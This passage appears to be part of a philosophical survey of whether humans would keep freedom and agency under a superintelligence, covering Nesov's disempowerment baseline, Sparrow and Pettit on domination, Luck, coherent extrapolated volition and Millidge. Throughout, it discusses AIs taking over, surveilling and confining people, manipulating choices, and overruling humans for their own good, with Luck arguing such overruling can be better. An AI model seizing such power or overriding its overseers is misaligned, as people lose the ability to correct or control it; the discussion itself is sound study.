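| Separate homes, with wishes granted within an energy limit | Very wide, and easy to ruin one's life with | Almost none, since people live apart | None |
| Government by the values of the 2020s | Narrower as people's own values change | Only what those values allow | Little beyond what the 2020s would approve |
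| A computer that runs everyone's scanned brains unsupervised | Safe only until someone masters the system | The same | Whoever masters it first could rule permanently |

Even in the safest version of this outcome, people would live under restrictions. Nesov expects the AIs to make humanity harmless, perhaps by giving people no direct access to the physical world. People might live inside a computer, where they could choose their work, friends and beliefs but couldn't build a machine that affected anything outside. He stresses that this wouldn't require altering anyone's mind. The AIs could also leave people in their bodies and watch them. Another commenter on Soares's essay estimates that several superintelligent police for each person would use little energy compared with that person's body. A town under such surveillance could still choose its own schools and building rules, but it couldn't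 hide a laboratory from the AIs.

Humanity's biggest decision about how to use its share might be how many people to have. A star like the Sun puts out enough energy to run about 4 × 10²⁴ human bodies. A population of eight billion that doubled every century would reach that limit in under 5,000 years, and a whole galaxy of such stars would delay this by less than 4,000 years. People would have to limit births, shorten lives or learn to live on less energy, for example as computer programs. They would be deciding part of what humanity becomes if the AI left that choice to them, but if it set a population quota, they would only be deciding who got the places.

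People would have no say over anything outside their share. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) explains that an AI might want the Sun because it contains most of the matter within four light-years, and that matter could be made into computers. The post predicts that the Sun will be dismantled even if humans stay in power. A commenter disagrees, arguing that in any roughly democratic system many people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies. Under Nesov's baseline, AIs would decide, and they could provide people with artificial light if they dismantled the Sun.

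The AIs would also decide what happened in the other galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Losing the Future*, also from the supplement to their book, puts the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness significantly below 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. If they are right, people might live contentedly around one star while the rest of the universe contained no conscious beings.

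Nesov sees the size of this loss as a reason to wait before building AIs that could take over. At a rate of one galaxy lost every three years, humanity would lose about 330 of 4 billion galaxies by waiting 1,000 years, compared with almost all of them under his baseline.

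## The view that even a kind superintelligence would end human freedom

The people in Nesov's baseline might live well around their one star, under AIs that could take it back at any time but had no wish to. According to the republican theory of freedom, they would still be unfree, because the AIs would have that power over them. The theory is named after the Roman republic, and its best-known living defender is the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies it to superintelligence and concludes that making a superintelligence kind would not make people free. He starts from Minsky's remark that people might become pets if they were lucky, and argues that anyone who needs luck to survive is already at somebody's mercy, even if they always stay lucky. On this view, people would not be free however much influence the AIs granted them.

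### Freedom as having no master

The Romans thought that a slave with a gentle master who always let him do as he liked was still not free, because he needed his master's permission. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit explains their view of freedom as having no "boss". Many people instead think of freedom as the absence of interference, so that someone is free as long as nobody stops her doing what she wants. That view has the awkward result that the slave would count as free.

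Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, writes that someone can interfere in a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving or manipulating the person choosing, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Domination requires only the power to interfere at will, so a boss who could fire an employee for speaking out about politics dominates her even while letting her say what she likes.

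Sparrow quotes three conditions from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other party;
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Ordinary laws need not make people unfree, because their interference need not be arbitrary. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if whoever interferes can do so as they please, without regard to the interests or opinions of the people affected. A tax office interferes with nearly everyone, but in a well-run democracy it can't decide at will whom to tax or how much to take. Pettit's test is contestability, which means that people must be able to challenge a decision more or less effectively if it doesn't answer to their interests or ideas.

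Pettit's later work puts more weight on control, and treats interference as arbitrary if the people subject to it don't control it. The two versions usually give the same result for human rulers, since rulers whom nobody controls tend to neglect other people's interests. They could give different results for a superintelligence, which might serve people's interests perfectly without anyone controlling it.

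Pettit says that power over someone makes her unfree as a person only if it reaches her basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing her own affairs, rather than just trivial choices. By his "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test is about reasons rather than feelings, since a brave slave might stare down his master and a timid citizen might look away from everyone.

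### Why kindness and consultation would not be enough

One reply to Sparrow is that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary, because it would interfere only when that was good for people. Sparrow answers that such an AI would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one, because power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The AI might also ask people what they wanted and then do it, acting as an executive rather than a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, because people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he thinks a free people's government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens who aren't convinced by its reasons must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. Listening to them and giving reasons is not enough. If a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to overthrow it, as the argument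 from dependence holds, it would consult people only by choice and could stop at any time.

The ability to overthrow a government may seem too much to require, since few people today have it. Pettit's own account of a free state relies more on everyday constraints. A state dominates its citizens if it can keep them from leaving, single some of them out, or choose whatever laws it likes. Citizens can prevent this through a constitution, independent courts, elections, lawsuits and protests. If the system works well enough, a woman who learns that the state is building a prison near her home has reason to think it was just tough luck, not a sign that officials were hostile to her.

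She might have equally good reason to think this under a kind superintelligence. But her confidence would rest on the AI's character, and Pettit wants it to rest on a system of control that citizens share. So Sparrow could drop the demand for a power of overthrow and keep his conclusion, as long as no weaker check would bind the AI.

Sparrow next considers an AI that never wants to harm people and never will. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Still, the AI could harm people if it wanted to, and on his reading of the theory, that power is enough for domination.

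Sparrow then applies the eyeball test. The AI would probably see people through security cameras, and looking into one wouldn't make anybody feel like the AI's equal. People would have reason to pander to the AI, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it harder to plan, because they would keep wondering how it might react. He thinks many women and employees will recognise this from living with or working under someone who could make trouble for them on a whim.

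This part of the argument is weaker if the AI is reliably kind. People who knew that it would never punish them would have little reason to fear it or pander to it, so they might pass the eyeball test even though the AI met all three of Pettit's conditions. A republican could reply that the reassurance has to come from something other than the AI's own will. But then the test adds nothing to the conditions, so it gives no independent support to the claim that people would be unfree.

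People's freedom may also depend on what they can reasonably believe about the AI. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, argues, with qualifications, that members of minorities who fear rogue police officers or harassers can be unfree because they believe they are. Whether they are unfree depends partly on what they are warranted in believing about the risk. By the same reasoning, two equally kind AIs might affect freedom differently if people had good evidence of only one AI's kindness.

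Sparrow also speculates about why researchers have paid so much attention to making AI friendly and so little to its power. He suspects that they think of freedom as non-interference, and that this view suits the wealthy technology investors who fund some of their work. That might explain the neglect, but it has no bearing on whether his argument is right.

### An AI that could not want to harm anyone

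The hardest case for Sparrow's argument is an AI designed so that it could never want to act against humanity. He accepts that preserving human freedom would take something like this, but raises two objections. First, it is unclear whether something with such limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore genuinely intelligent. Second, even if such limits were possible, he doubts that people could impose them on a superintelligence. He adds that making an AI's motives unchangeable could make matters worse, because its idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.

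Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disputes the first answer. You are probably incapable of desiring to torture an innocent child for fun, and that doesn't stop you from being an agent. Luck allows that someone incapable of many more desires might less clearly be an agent. But philosophers who describe God as perfectly good hold that God can't have immoral desires, and they don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent.

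Luck seems right about this. Sparrow's first answer would also undermine his own objection, because Pettit defines domination as being subject to the power of another agent. If the machine weren't an agent, people would depend on it roughly as they depend on the weather, which can ruin them but has no will. They would still have reason to worry about the machine breaking down, but Sparrow would need a different objection.

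The doubt about whether anyone could build such an AI is more serious, but it doesn't show that the AI would dominate people if it were built. That would depend on what its design ruled out. An AI that could never act against people's interests, as it understood them, might ban mountaineering because too many climbers die, and no petition or vote would change its mind. This would be domination on the version of Pettit's theory that emphasises control. An AI that could never act against a decision people had reached together would be more like an incorruptible civil servant. The danger would then come from whoever controlled the decision, such as a majority that wanted to persecute its neighbours.

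### Luck's case for accepting a master

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in four lines:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to have no master.
3. Anyone who should want to have no master should hope that a friendly superintelligence never exists.
4. So people should hope that a friendly superintelligence never exists.

He then replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God". He assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, and could intervene in human affairs even if God never does. Sparrow's reasons all seem to carry over. Like the kind dictator, God is benevolent, but people couldn't remove God from power or meet God as equals, even if God listened to them. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope God doesn't exist. People who hope God does exist, whether or not they believe it,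 must reject one of the premises.

This won't persuade a republican who is willing to say that God would be a master too. Luck's parallel also leaves out that some people may get to decide for everyone else whether to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody decides whether God exists. One could be glad to discover a benevolent God and still object to a company creating a ruler. Luck makes a similar argument about a benevolent alien civilisation strong enough to interfere with humans, and the same reply applies, since humans wouldn't have created the aliens.

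Luck himself rejects the first premise. He imagines that humanity uses a friendly AI to develop technologies that make people decadent. They come to fear losing their luxuries and decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. Humanity then destroys or dominates all sentient life, unless the AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops the attack. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops the attack is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

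He concludes that we should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. Optimal freedom is the most freedom people can have under a ruler that could interfere with them but would do so only when that was right. Such a ruler would give weight to freedom, so it would let a parent scold a child a little too harshly, but it would stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

The story supports a narrower conclusion than Luck draws from it. According to Pettit, a basic liberty must be something everybody can enjoy at the same time. Attacking one's neighbours can't be such a liberty, at least if alien neighbours count. A power that could only stop such attacks would therefore leave people's basic liberties alone. But a superintelligence able to stop a war between civilisations could also close newspapers and forbid marriages, and Sparrow objects to that wider power. Luck's best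 reply would be that nothing weaker could restrain a humanity with such weapons, which may be true.

Luck accepts that people would be less free under the AI's domination but argues that this might not be bad. He and Sparrow therefore largely agree about how the AI would affect freedom and disagree about what freedom is worth. Even that disagreement is limited, because both qualify their positions. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he says they should see the prospect as a threat. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

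That doubt matters because Luck's case depends on the ruler being rightly disposed. Readers of his story know that the AI is right and the humans are wrong, but the people living through it would know only that the AI had overruled them and claimed to have a good reason. A badly disposed AI could make the same claim, and people would have no remedy if they found out it was lying.

Luck also cites a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he describes. Luck takes this to hint that Pettit might welcome a superintelligence where Sparrow wouldn't, though he grants that it may be only a rhetorical flourish. The passage is weak evidence for that reading, because although incorruptible officials would help a republic, Pettit's citizens would still need a way to control them.

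### What the comparison with parents supports

Parents also have great power over their children, who can't vote them out, and most of us think children need parents. Luck uses this to argue that domination is sometimes acceptable. He relies on Gheaus (2020), who argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that removing all domination from child-rearing would harm children. Whoever raises a child has to make many quick decisions, sometimes for their own convenience, and their closeness with the child would suffer if officials checked every decision. So children have an interest in being raised by people who have some dominating power over them, but not in those people misusing it.

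Luck notes that Gheaus wants the least dominating arrangement possible, and that adults lack the vulnerabilities that help justify power over children. But Gheaus's conclusions are less favourable to a ruling AI than Luck's use of them suggests. She thinks even justified domination is regrettable. She also thinks parents now have far more power than children's interests require, such as the power to refuse vaccinations that would benefit the child. Her main complaint is that parents can shut other adults out of a child's life. She proposes compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting, so that every child has several adults to turn to and none of them can exclude the others.

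A single superintelligence would be the kind of monopoly that Gheaus wants to break up. People who thought it was treating them badly would have nobody of comparable strength to turn to. Several superintelligences that couldn't exclude one another would come closer to her model, provided they didn't act together against people. Gheaus also wants children to gain freedom as they grow up, and children eventually leave home. Humans might never catch up with a superintelligence, so the arrangement might have no natural end.

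Much of Gheaus's justification for parental power doesn't apply to a superintelligence either. Closeness with a parent is good for a child, and it requires the parent to have some unmonitored power. It is hard to see what humanity would gain from leaving a superintelligence unmonitored, unless monitoring made it much less useful. Adults accept some domination for the sake of love, because people they love can hurt them, but Gheaus points out that they can leave, even if they lose a lot by doing so.

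### Whether exposure to power is a loss in itself

Sparrow's argument fails if unused power doesn't make the people exposed to it less free. Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, isolates this question with an example, retold in Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025). A gentle giant is strong enough to interfere with everyone in a community but doesn't want to, so he goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say that he still dominates the community, since he could change his mind and come back.

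Kramer and Ian Carter think that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. In the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, Goldwater notes that they accept an implication Pettit rejects, that whether a master will interfere with a slave is a matter of probability. On Kramer and Carter's view, making a superintelligence reliably kind would protect people's freedom directly by making interference less likely, so the effort to create friendly AI might be the most important thing anyone could do for freedom. Sparrow calls that effort a distraction and argues that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider AI research altogether.

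The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a different objection to Pettit in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks people really object to being another person's inferior, and that republicans are wrong to object to mere possibilities. He argues that because other people could always band together against you, the republican view implies that everyone is always dominated. If people can't escape exposure to power anyway, a superintelligence would hardly be what took away their freedom.

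Pettit replies by separating two kinds of possibility. Your present employer may be able to fire you at will, and a harsher employer may one day buy the firm. Both give you reason to worry, depending on how likely harm is. But only your present employer has power over you now, and Pettit thinks this is a separate ground for complaint, however unlikely the employer is to use that power.

Pettit also says that strangers who could overpower you if they cooperated don't dominate you unless they have a shared plan and know they could carry it out. For example, the rules of the road help drivers avoid collisions but give them no plan for attacking cyclists together. This exception wouldn't cover a superintelligence, which could make its own plans and would presumably know how strong it was. If Pettit is right, an unbuilt superintelligence is only a risk to freedom, but building one would immediately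 make people less free, even if it never did anything to them.

Kolodny's alternative implies that humans couldn't be a superintelligence's inferiors in the relevant sense, because he thinks only natural persons can make someone their inferior and a superintelligence isn't one. He thinks it would be a kind of category mistake to say that a corporation or a state did so. A few executives who ruled everyone else through an obedient superintelligence, however, could make people their inferiors. Handing power from those executives to the machine would then remove the complaint about inferiority, though most people wouldn't regard that as an escape. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, but he thinks inferiority to another person is more clearly so.

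Even if Kolodny extended his account to AI, kindness would count for more in it than in Pettit's. For Kolodny, unequal power makes someone an inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. Pettit's example of Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, illustrates the difference. If Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted the power the law gave him, Nora might no longer be his inferior, but he would still dominate her in Pettit's sense. An AI could also regret its power, but people might still submit to it by feeling grateful that it had spared them, and that gratitude would be hard to avoid if it really had.

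Icardi thinks the two sides are closer than Kolodny suggests, and draws on Dorothea Gädeke's account of domination. Gädeke argues that a mugger dominates his victim only if his power over them comes from the way society is organised, as a man's power over a woman may in a sexist society, and not if he just happens to catch someone alone. By this standard, a superintelligence that ran the courts, the banks and the power stations would clearly dominate people. One that stayed in orbit and took no part in human affairs would be more like the giant on his hill, and it is less clear what Gädeke's account implies about it.

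The republican case relies heavily on the example of a kind master's slave, who most readers feel sure is unfree. But slavery is wrong for many reasons, as the philosopher Jake Zuehl observes in a passage that Pettit quotes. A real master may lose his temper, sell his slaves to pay a debt, or die and leave them to a cruel son. An AI with perfectly stable goodwill would do none of these things, so someone could be certain that the slave is unfree and still doubt that the AI's subjects would be unfree. Like the slave, however, the subjects would have no way to change things except persuasion if they came to think the AI was wrong about something important.

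## The view that human decisions would remain human decisions

Vladimir Nesov, who expects AIs to keep nearly all the matter and energy within reach, thinks people's decisions would remain their own even if a superintelligence ran every detail of their world. A slave likewise makes his own choices even though his master can overrule them, and republican theorists object to the master's power without denying this. Nesov argues for his view in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* (2024) and *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), which both start from a comparison with physics.

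### Physics carries out your decisions too

In Nesov's view, you lose agency over an action only if you lose your own influence over it, and something else can gain influence without taking away yours. When you lift a cup, the laws of physics govern every atom in your arm and brain. If those laws leave nothing to chance, someone who knew enough could have predicted before your birth that you would lift it. Most of us would still say that you lifted it, for your own reasons. Nesov asks why a superintelligence should be any different, even if it knew in advance what you would do or carried out your decisions for you without your noticing.

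This is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if the past and the laws of nature make everything they do inevitable. Most philosophers working today are compatibilists, according to Maden's *Compatibilism* (2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two worries that the view has to answer: if everything is inevitable, nobody could ever have done otherwise, and nobody is the ultimate source of what they do. Early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes replied that being free means doing what you want with nothing in the way. But someone who is hallucinating may also do what she wants, so later compatibilists have looked for a further condition, such as that the person would respond to good reasons.

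The philosopher Harry Frankfurt answered the first worry with an example. Black wants Jones to shoot Smith, and secretly plans to manipulate him into it if he shows any sign of wavering. Jones shoots Smith without wavering, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he acted for his own reasons and seems responsible. Philosophers still dispute the example. If Frankfurt is right, people could make their own decisions even under a superintelligence that would have stepped in had they decided differently.

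But Smith would have been shot whatever Jones decided, even though the decision was Jones's own. So even if Nesov is right that people's decisions would remain their own, those decisions might not shape the future.

Nesov also compares a person to a computer program. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine instructions, often rearranging it heavily to make it run faster. The meaning of the original code still determines what the machine does, even if somebody deletes it. Nesov thinks proteins and brain cells are like the machine instructions, a clumsy way of running a person. A superintelligence might run the same person better, but the person would still be the reason for what she did.

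### Defying a prediction

Nesov points out that if a superintelligence showed you a formal proof of what you were about to do, you could decide to do something else, and then the proof could not have been correct. The proof could be the reason for your action only if you always did what such proofs predicted, which he thinks is "no way to live".

A commenter on his post treats a person as a function *f* that turns inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and so on into an action. If *a* is a proof that the person will do *A*, they may not do *A* once they have seen it. For example, a woman who always defies predictions will drink coffee if told she will drink tea, and tea if told she will drink coffee, so no prediction she hears about her drink can come true. Most people don't always defy predictions, so an AI could often find one that would come true even if they heard it. The AI might also control *b* and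 *c*, such as how tired they were or whether the kitchen smelled of coffee.

Another commenter doubts that an AI would show anyone a proof, and thinks it would instead start from the decision it wanted and work out what the person had to hear to make that decision. The woman who defies predictions would be easy to steer, since anyone who wanted her to drink coffee could falsely predict tea. Her defiance stops an AI from settling her choice with an honest announcement, but it doesn't protect her from manipulation, and Nesov doesn't claim that it does. He treats manipulation as a way of changing someone into something else, so he needs an account of what it takes to remain yourself.

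### Which life histories count

This view is easier to defend for a computer program's decisions than for a person's. A computer has to follow a program's code to run that program at all. If a calculator's maker rigs it to answer 57 to 7 × 8, he has built a machine that doesn't multiply, and 7 × 8 is still 56. People's decisions depend much more on their circumstances. The same woman might become a nun or a banker depending on whom she meets at twenty, so a superintelligence could influence her choice by arranging whom she meets.

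Nesov's solution is to consider all the lives she might lead, instead of only the one she actually leads. The construction has four steps:

1. Take every history the person could have, in full detail, under every possible set of events and influences. Each life depends partly on those events, but the whole collection depends only on her, much as a program's code determines what it would do with every input.
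2. Discard the histories in which something rewrites her into somebody else. This might mean keeping only lives that contain no superintelligences or brilliant swindlers, or lives in which her thinking improves gently, with tools she is free to use.
3. Treat what she decides across the remaining histories, taken together, as the standard for her legitimate decisions.
4. As far as possible, let her decisions within those histories settle which histories count and how to combine them. Nesov expects this to produce "some sort of fixpoint", meaning a set of answers that supports itself.

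The woman might have to decide whether to give up her body and live as a computer program. In one life she nurses her dying father and comes to think of bodies as a nuisance. In another she takes up dancing and wouldn't consider giving up hers. In a third, an AI makes sure that she never meets anyone who enjoys having a body. Nesov would presumably discard the third life, but she reaches different views in the other two without anyone having tricked her. In a reply to a commenter, he says he hopes that a person's views will agree to some extent across her possible lives, even if only within smaller clusters of those lives.

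The philosopher John Martin Fischer makes a similar argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with three musicians. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. Jerry Garcia, cast as a benevolent demon, will make him play if he changes his mind. To test whether Zappa's playing responds to reasons, Fischer removes Garcia and asks whether Zappa would switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked. He would, so Fischer counts his playing as free, but doesn't conclude that Zappa could have stopped while Garcia was there.

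Nesov's histories have the same limit. The woman would still have to live in a world with a superintelligence, even if the histories showed exactly what she would decide in its absence.

### Why a superintelligence would have to consult people

Nesov concludes that a superintelligence could do almost anything for people except make their decisions. If it chose an answer without finding out how the woman would decide, the answer wouldn't be hers. If it intervened in her possible lives to help her decide, it would influence the answer, and too much influence would also stop the answer from being hers. She could ask for help in the possible lives where it was available. Otherwise, she would have to work out what to do herself.

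This view is partly true by definition, and a commenter on the 2024 post asks whether it also means that people can't help one another decide. Nesov allows that a superintelligence could help with the means to someone's ends. But means and decisions can be hard to separate. The commenter imagines a superintelligence that helps you find a spouse by hacking a stranger's self-driving taxi so that it bumps into your car when you are both in the right mood to meet someone. The commenter compares this to a friend who seats two single people together at dinner. In both cases the two people would choose each other, but the superintelligence could be nearly certain that they would marry, and the friend couldn't.

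A superintelligence could also consult people without speaking to them. It could work out the woman's decisions from a good enough model of her, even if she existed only in the model. Nesov thinks she would be doing the deciding just as much in that case. On his account, people will always be needed to make their own decisions, though they may not need bodies to do so.

### What humanity would want if it knew better

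The best-known plan for having an AI act on what people would decide is much older. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, roughly what he would want if he knew better. Under the plan, an AI would work out humanity's volition, meaning "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

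Some volitions are much further from people's present wishes than others. Fred would readily agree that he wanted box B, but he might not understand what a far wiser version of himself wanted. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that the AI should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, that is probably a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Before finishing the paper, he decided that this rule might belong in the world the AI created rather than in its initial design.

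The AI would need to know a lot about people, but people would not have to do much themselves. It might read their brain states or use approximate models of their minds. Yudkowsky would like his own choices to count, but he guesses that the plan could work even if they didn't, because the AI would be estimating the wishes of a whole population. He expects people to want only emergency help from it. Where their future depended on decisions they hadn't yet made, it would leave the options open. Once people were wise enough that their decisions matched their volitions, they could vote directly.

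People also couldn't use the AI as an oracle on moral questions. If they stopped thinking and asked it what they would want, the AI would be extrapolating the views of people whose only way to decide was to ask it. Nesov has a similar worry about people who follow a superintelligence's answers merely because it gave them. But he suspects that imposing an extrapolated volition from outside misses the point, because making your own decisions is very close to defining what you value. He proposes replacing extrapolated volition with his collection of histories.

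| | Nesov's histories | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions the AI works out | One person's | Humanity's as a whole |
| How people change along the way | As they choose, in lives without tampering | Towards knowing more, thinking faster and being who they wish they were |
| What the AI needs to know | How the person would decide in many different lives | Roughly where people's wishes would agree |
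| What living people have to do | Nothing, unless their decisions in those lives call for it | Nothing at first, then vote when they are ready |
| What happens if the results conflict | The person's own decisions guide how to combine them | The AI leaves options open, or shuts down if the conflict is too great |

Yudkowsky starts with humanity as a whole because a group can later decide to give each person control over their own life. If the AI began by granting each person's wishes separately, nobody could rewrite the rules for how those wishes affected one another, and any mistake by the programmers would be permanent. He accepts that 80% of humanity might use this collective power to disenfranchise the other 20%. Nesov's construction avoids that danger by considering each person separately, but it therefore doesn't explain how billions of people's legitimate decisions would combine into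 a collective decision, such as whether humanity should leave Earth.

### Circumstances chosen with an aim

A superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, might have plans for people. A commenter on the 2024 post argues that you control an outcome if you can predict how it depends on its inputs, work backwards from the result you want, and choose the inputs accordingly. For example, someone who puts a kettle on a lit stove boils the water, even though she doesn't direct the molecules.

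Yudkowsky had already considered the comparison with physics in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He imagines an AI that ensures you end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself. But if you had stayed in bed, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million, so you would have ended up with the same amount.

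Now suppose the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 whatever you do. If you earn *e* dollars, you end up with $1,000,000 + *e*, so every dollar you earn adds to your total. The second gift is 4,000 times larger than the first, yet it leaves you with more control over your final total. Yudkowsky adds that this extra control would disappear if the AI had chosen the gift so that you would end up with exactly $1,999,750.

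Physics is like the flat gift in this respect. Gravity doesn't change to offset what people do, so they can learn how it works and build aeroplanes. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could similarly help people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use.

This difference also helps with a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as serious for several compatibilist theories. If manipulation makes people unfree because their motives come from outside them, determinism seems to make everyone unfree for the same reason. Yudkowsky's example suggests that the two cases differ, at least for influence over outcomes, because a manipulator with a fixed aim can compensate for whatever you decide and the distant past can't.

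*Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* (2022) describes a future in which human choice is an illusion because an AI can predict people better than they predict themselves and arrange any outcome it likes. One commenter replies that an AI could have the ability to manipulate people but be designed not to want to. Another commenter imagines an AI that arranges the world so that you sip your water at 10:04:22 rather than 10:04:25 because that is very slightly better, and thinks people would then have lost all control, though not necessarily their agency. Nesov's argument is more convincing if agency means only what people could keep in such a world, but most people who ask whether humans would shape their future want to know about control.

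In reply to the kettle objection, Nesov says that a person under such strong manipulation is no longer present, so what she does isn't her decision. This preserves his claim that nobody else can make your decisions, but only by allowing that you might no longer be present to make them. A commenter asks what has gone, and whether it would come back if the AI disappeared. Someone who repeats whatever a cult leader tells her may have chosen to obey, and could still change her mind.

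Nesov's idea of a membrane is more helpful. It would limit both what could reach a person and how others could use information about her to choose it. An AI that couldn't use what it knew about her to pick her news would have much less power to steer her, even if it controlled the newspapers.

### Who decides which histories are legitimate

Somebody has to choose the histories that the construction starts with. Nesov wants to leave most of this choice to the person herself, but her possible selves may disagree about it. For example, a man who grows up in a strict sect might stay in some lives and leave in others. The selves who stay think that bad company ruined those who left, while the selves who leave think that the sect brainwashed those who stayed. Each group approves of its own lives and rejects the other's, so there are two stable answers. Whoever picked the starting histories might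 have determined which one he got.

Yudkowsky admits that his plan has this problem too. Different starting definitions of volition might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind much, as long as people end up somewhere nice to live, and he notes that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could also change the result. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. But as he says, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." If a superintelligence made that first choice for the man from the sect, it could influence everything he later decided while appearing only to carry out his wishes.

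Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that your hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value unless you choose to let them. If so, you would still have to decide, in your actual life, which of them to listen to.

### Decisions made in lives that nobody lived

Suppose the AI works out that a woman would legitimately choose to have two children and live by the sea, and then arranges it. She might feel that somebody else had lived part of her life for her. *Free to Optimize* defends this kind of complaint, arguing that people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just to believe they are steering them. Nesov answers that her legitimate decisions might include keeping a physical form. They could presumably also include making her choices herself, in which case an AI that followed her decisions would have to let her make those choices.

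That doesn't help if she disagrees with what the AI has worked out. Nesov thinks the histories are a much more reliable guide to her legitimate decisions than whatever she might ask for when facing a superintelligent world directly. An AI that took this as an instruction could overrule her on the grounds that it was carrying out her own decisions. Yudkowsky sees the danger when humans do this to one another, and wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. But he thinks different precautions apply to AI.

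The simulated people may also be conscious. Yudkowsky hopes that an AI could make rough predictions about people without creating new ones, though he concedes that ruling out conscious simulations might make the predictions less accurate or biased. Nesov is happy for people to exist only in a superintelligence's imagination, and expects most readers to find this too transhumanist. But if imagined people are real enough to make decisions, they may also be able to suffer, and an AI that simulated a life in detail before discarding it might have made someone live it.

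Even a perfect version of the construction wouldn't give an AI a reason to use it. Nesov says a superintelligence may ignore humans, just as a giant asteroid may hit Earth. He argues only that the existence of something far more capable wouldn't by itself make people unnecessary to their own decisions. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he describes avoiding coercion as one aim a superintelligence might have, depending on what the world was like before it took over. If people could act on their own decisions only because an AI had this aim, the AI would be granting them their influence.

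## The view that people could live good and meaningful lives without a say

Most people have hardly any share in humanity's current influence over its future, even if influence granted by an AI may seem a poor substitute for it. In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that if humanity gradually lost control of its future to AI, this might make little practical difference to most people. He agrees that the loss would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but doubts that an ordinary person would mind it much.

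### What an ordinary person has to lose

Millidge describes the life of someone with a typical job. If she left, somebody much like her would replace her. Whether she can afford a home or a family depends on bankers, officials and economic forces that she can't influence. Her vote almost never decides anything, and the politician she helps to elect may ignore every promise. Nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones, or whether her employer should move her job abroad. Even her children will probably drift away from her beliefs.

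Yet Millidge thinks people like her are reasonably happy. They enjoy their friends, find deep meaning in their families and hobbies, and have no wish to control the galaxy. So he asks why it should matter to her whether the scientists, bankers and engineers who shape her world are humans or AIs.

He thinks her life might even improve. The descendants of aristocrats have lost nearly all their institutional power, but they have electricity and modern medicine, while their powerful ancestors could die of smallpox. Millidge says a billionth of the stars in the observable universe would give humanity hundreds of galaxies, but most galaxies there are out of reach. A billionth of the 4 billion that Nesov counts as reachable is four galaxies, or about 400 billion stars. Millidge thinks a single dominant superintelligence would give people nothing unless someone had successfully aligned it, and that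 fierce competition among many AIs could take away whatever people had. His argument is about how much having influence would matter to people who were otherwise doing well.

This argument moves too quickly from individuals to groups. Suppose a million people vote and the winner gets 550,000 votes. No single voter decided the result, but if 50,001 of the winner's supporters had voted for the other candidate, that candidate would have won. Strikes and revolts work the same way. One worker who stays at home achieves nothing, but ten thousand can close a port. Millidge attributes the food, housing and healthcare that poor people now get from the state to the charity of a much richer society. Wealth did make these things affordable, but many governments introduced them when workers could vote and strike.

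A superintelligence could also take away these collective powers. A strike puts pressure only on an employer who needs the workers, and an election changes a government only if whoever controls the police accepts the result. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Millidge's typical worker would then lose both her own tiny share of power and some protection that other people's shares now give her even when she doesn't vote.

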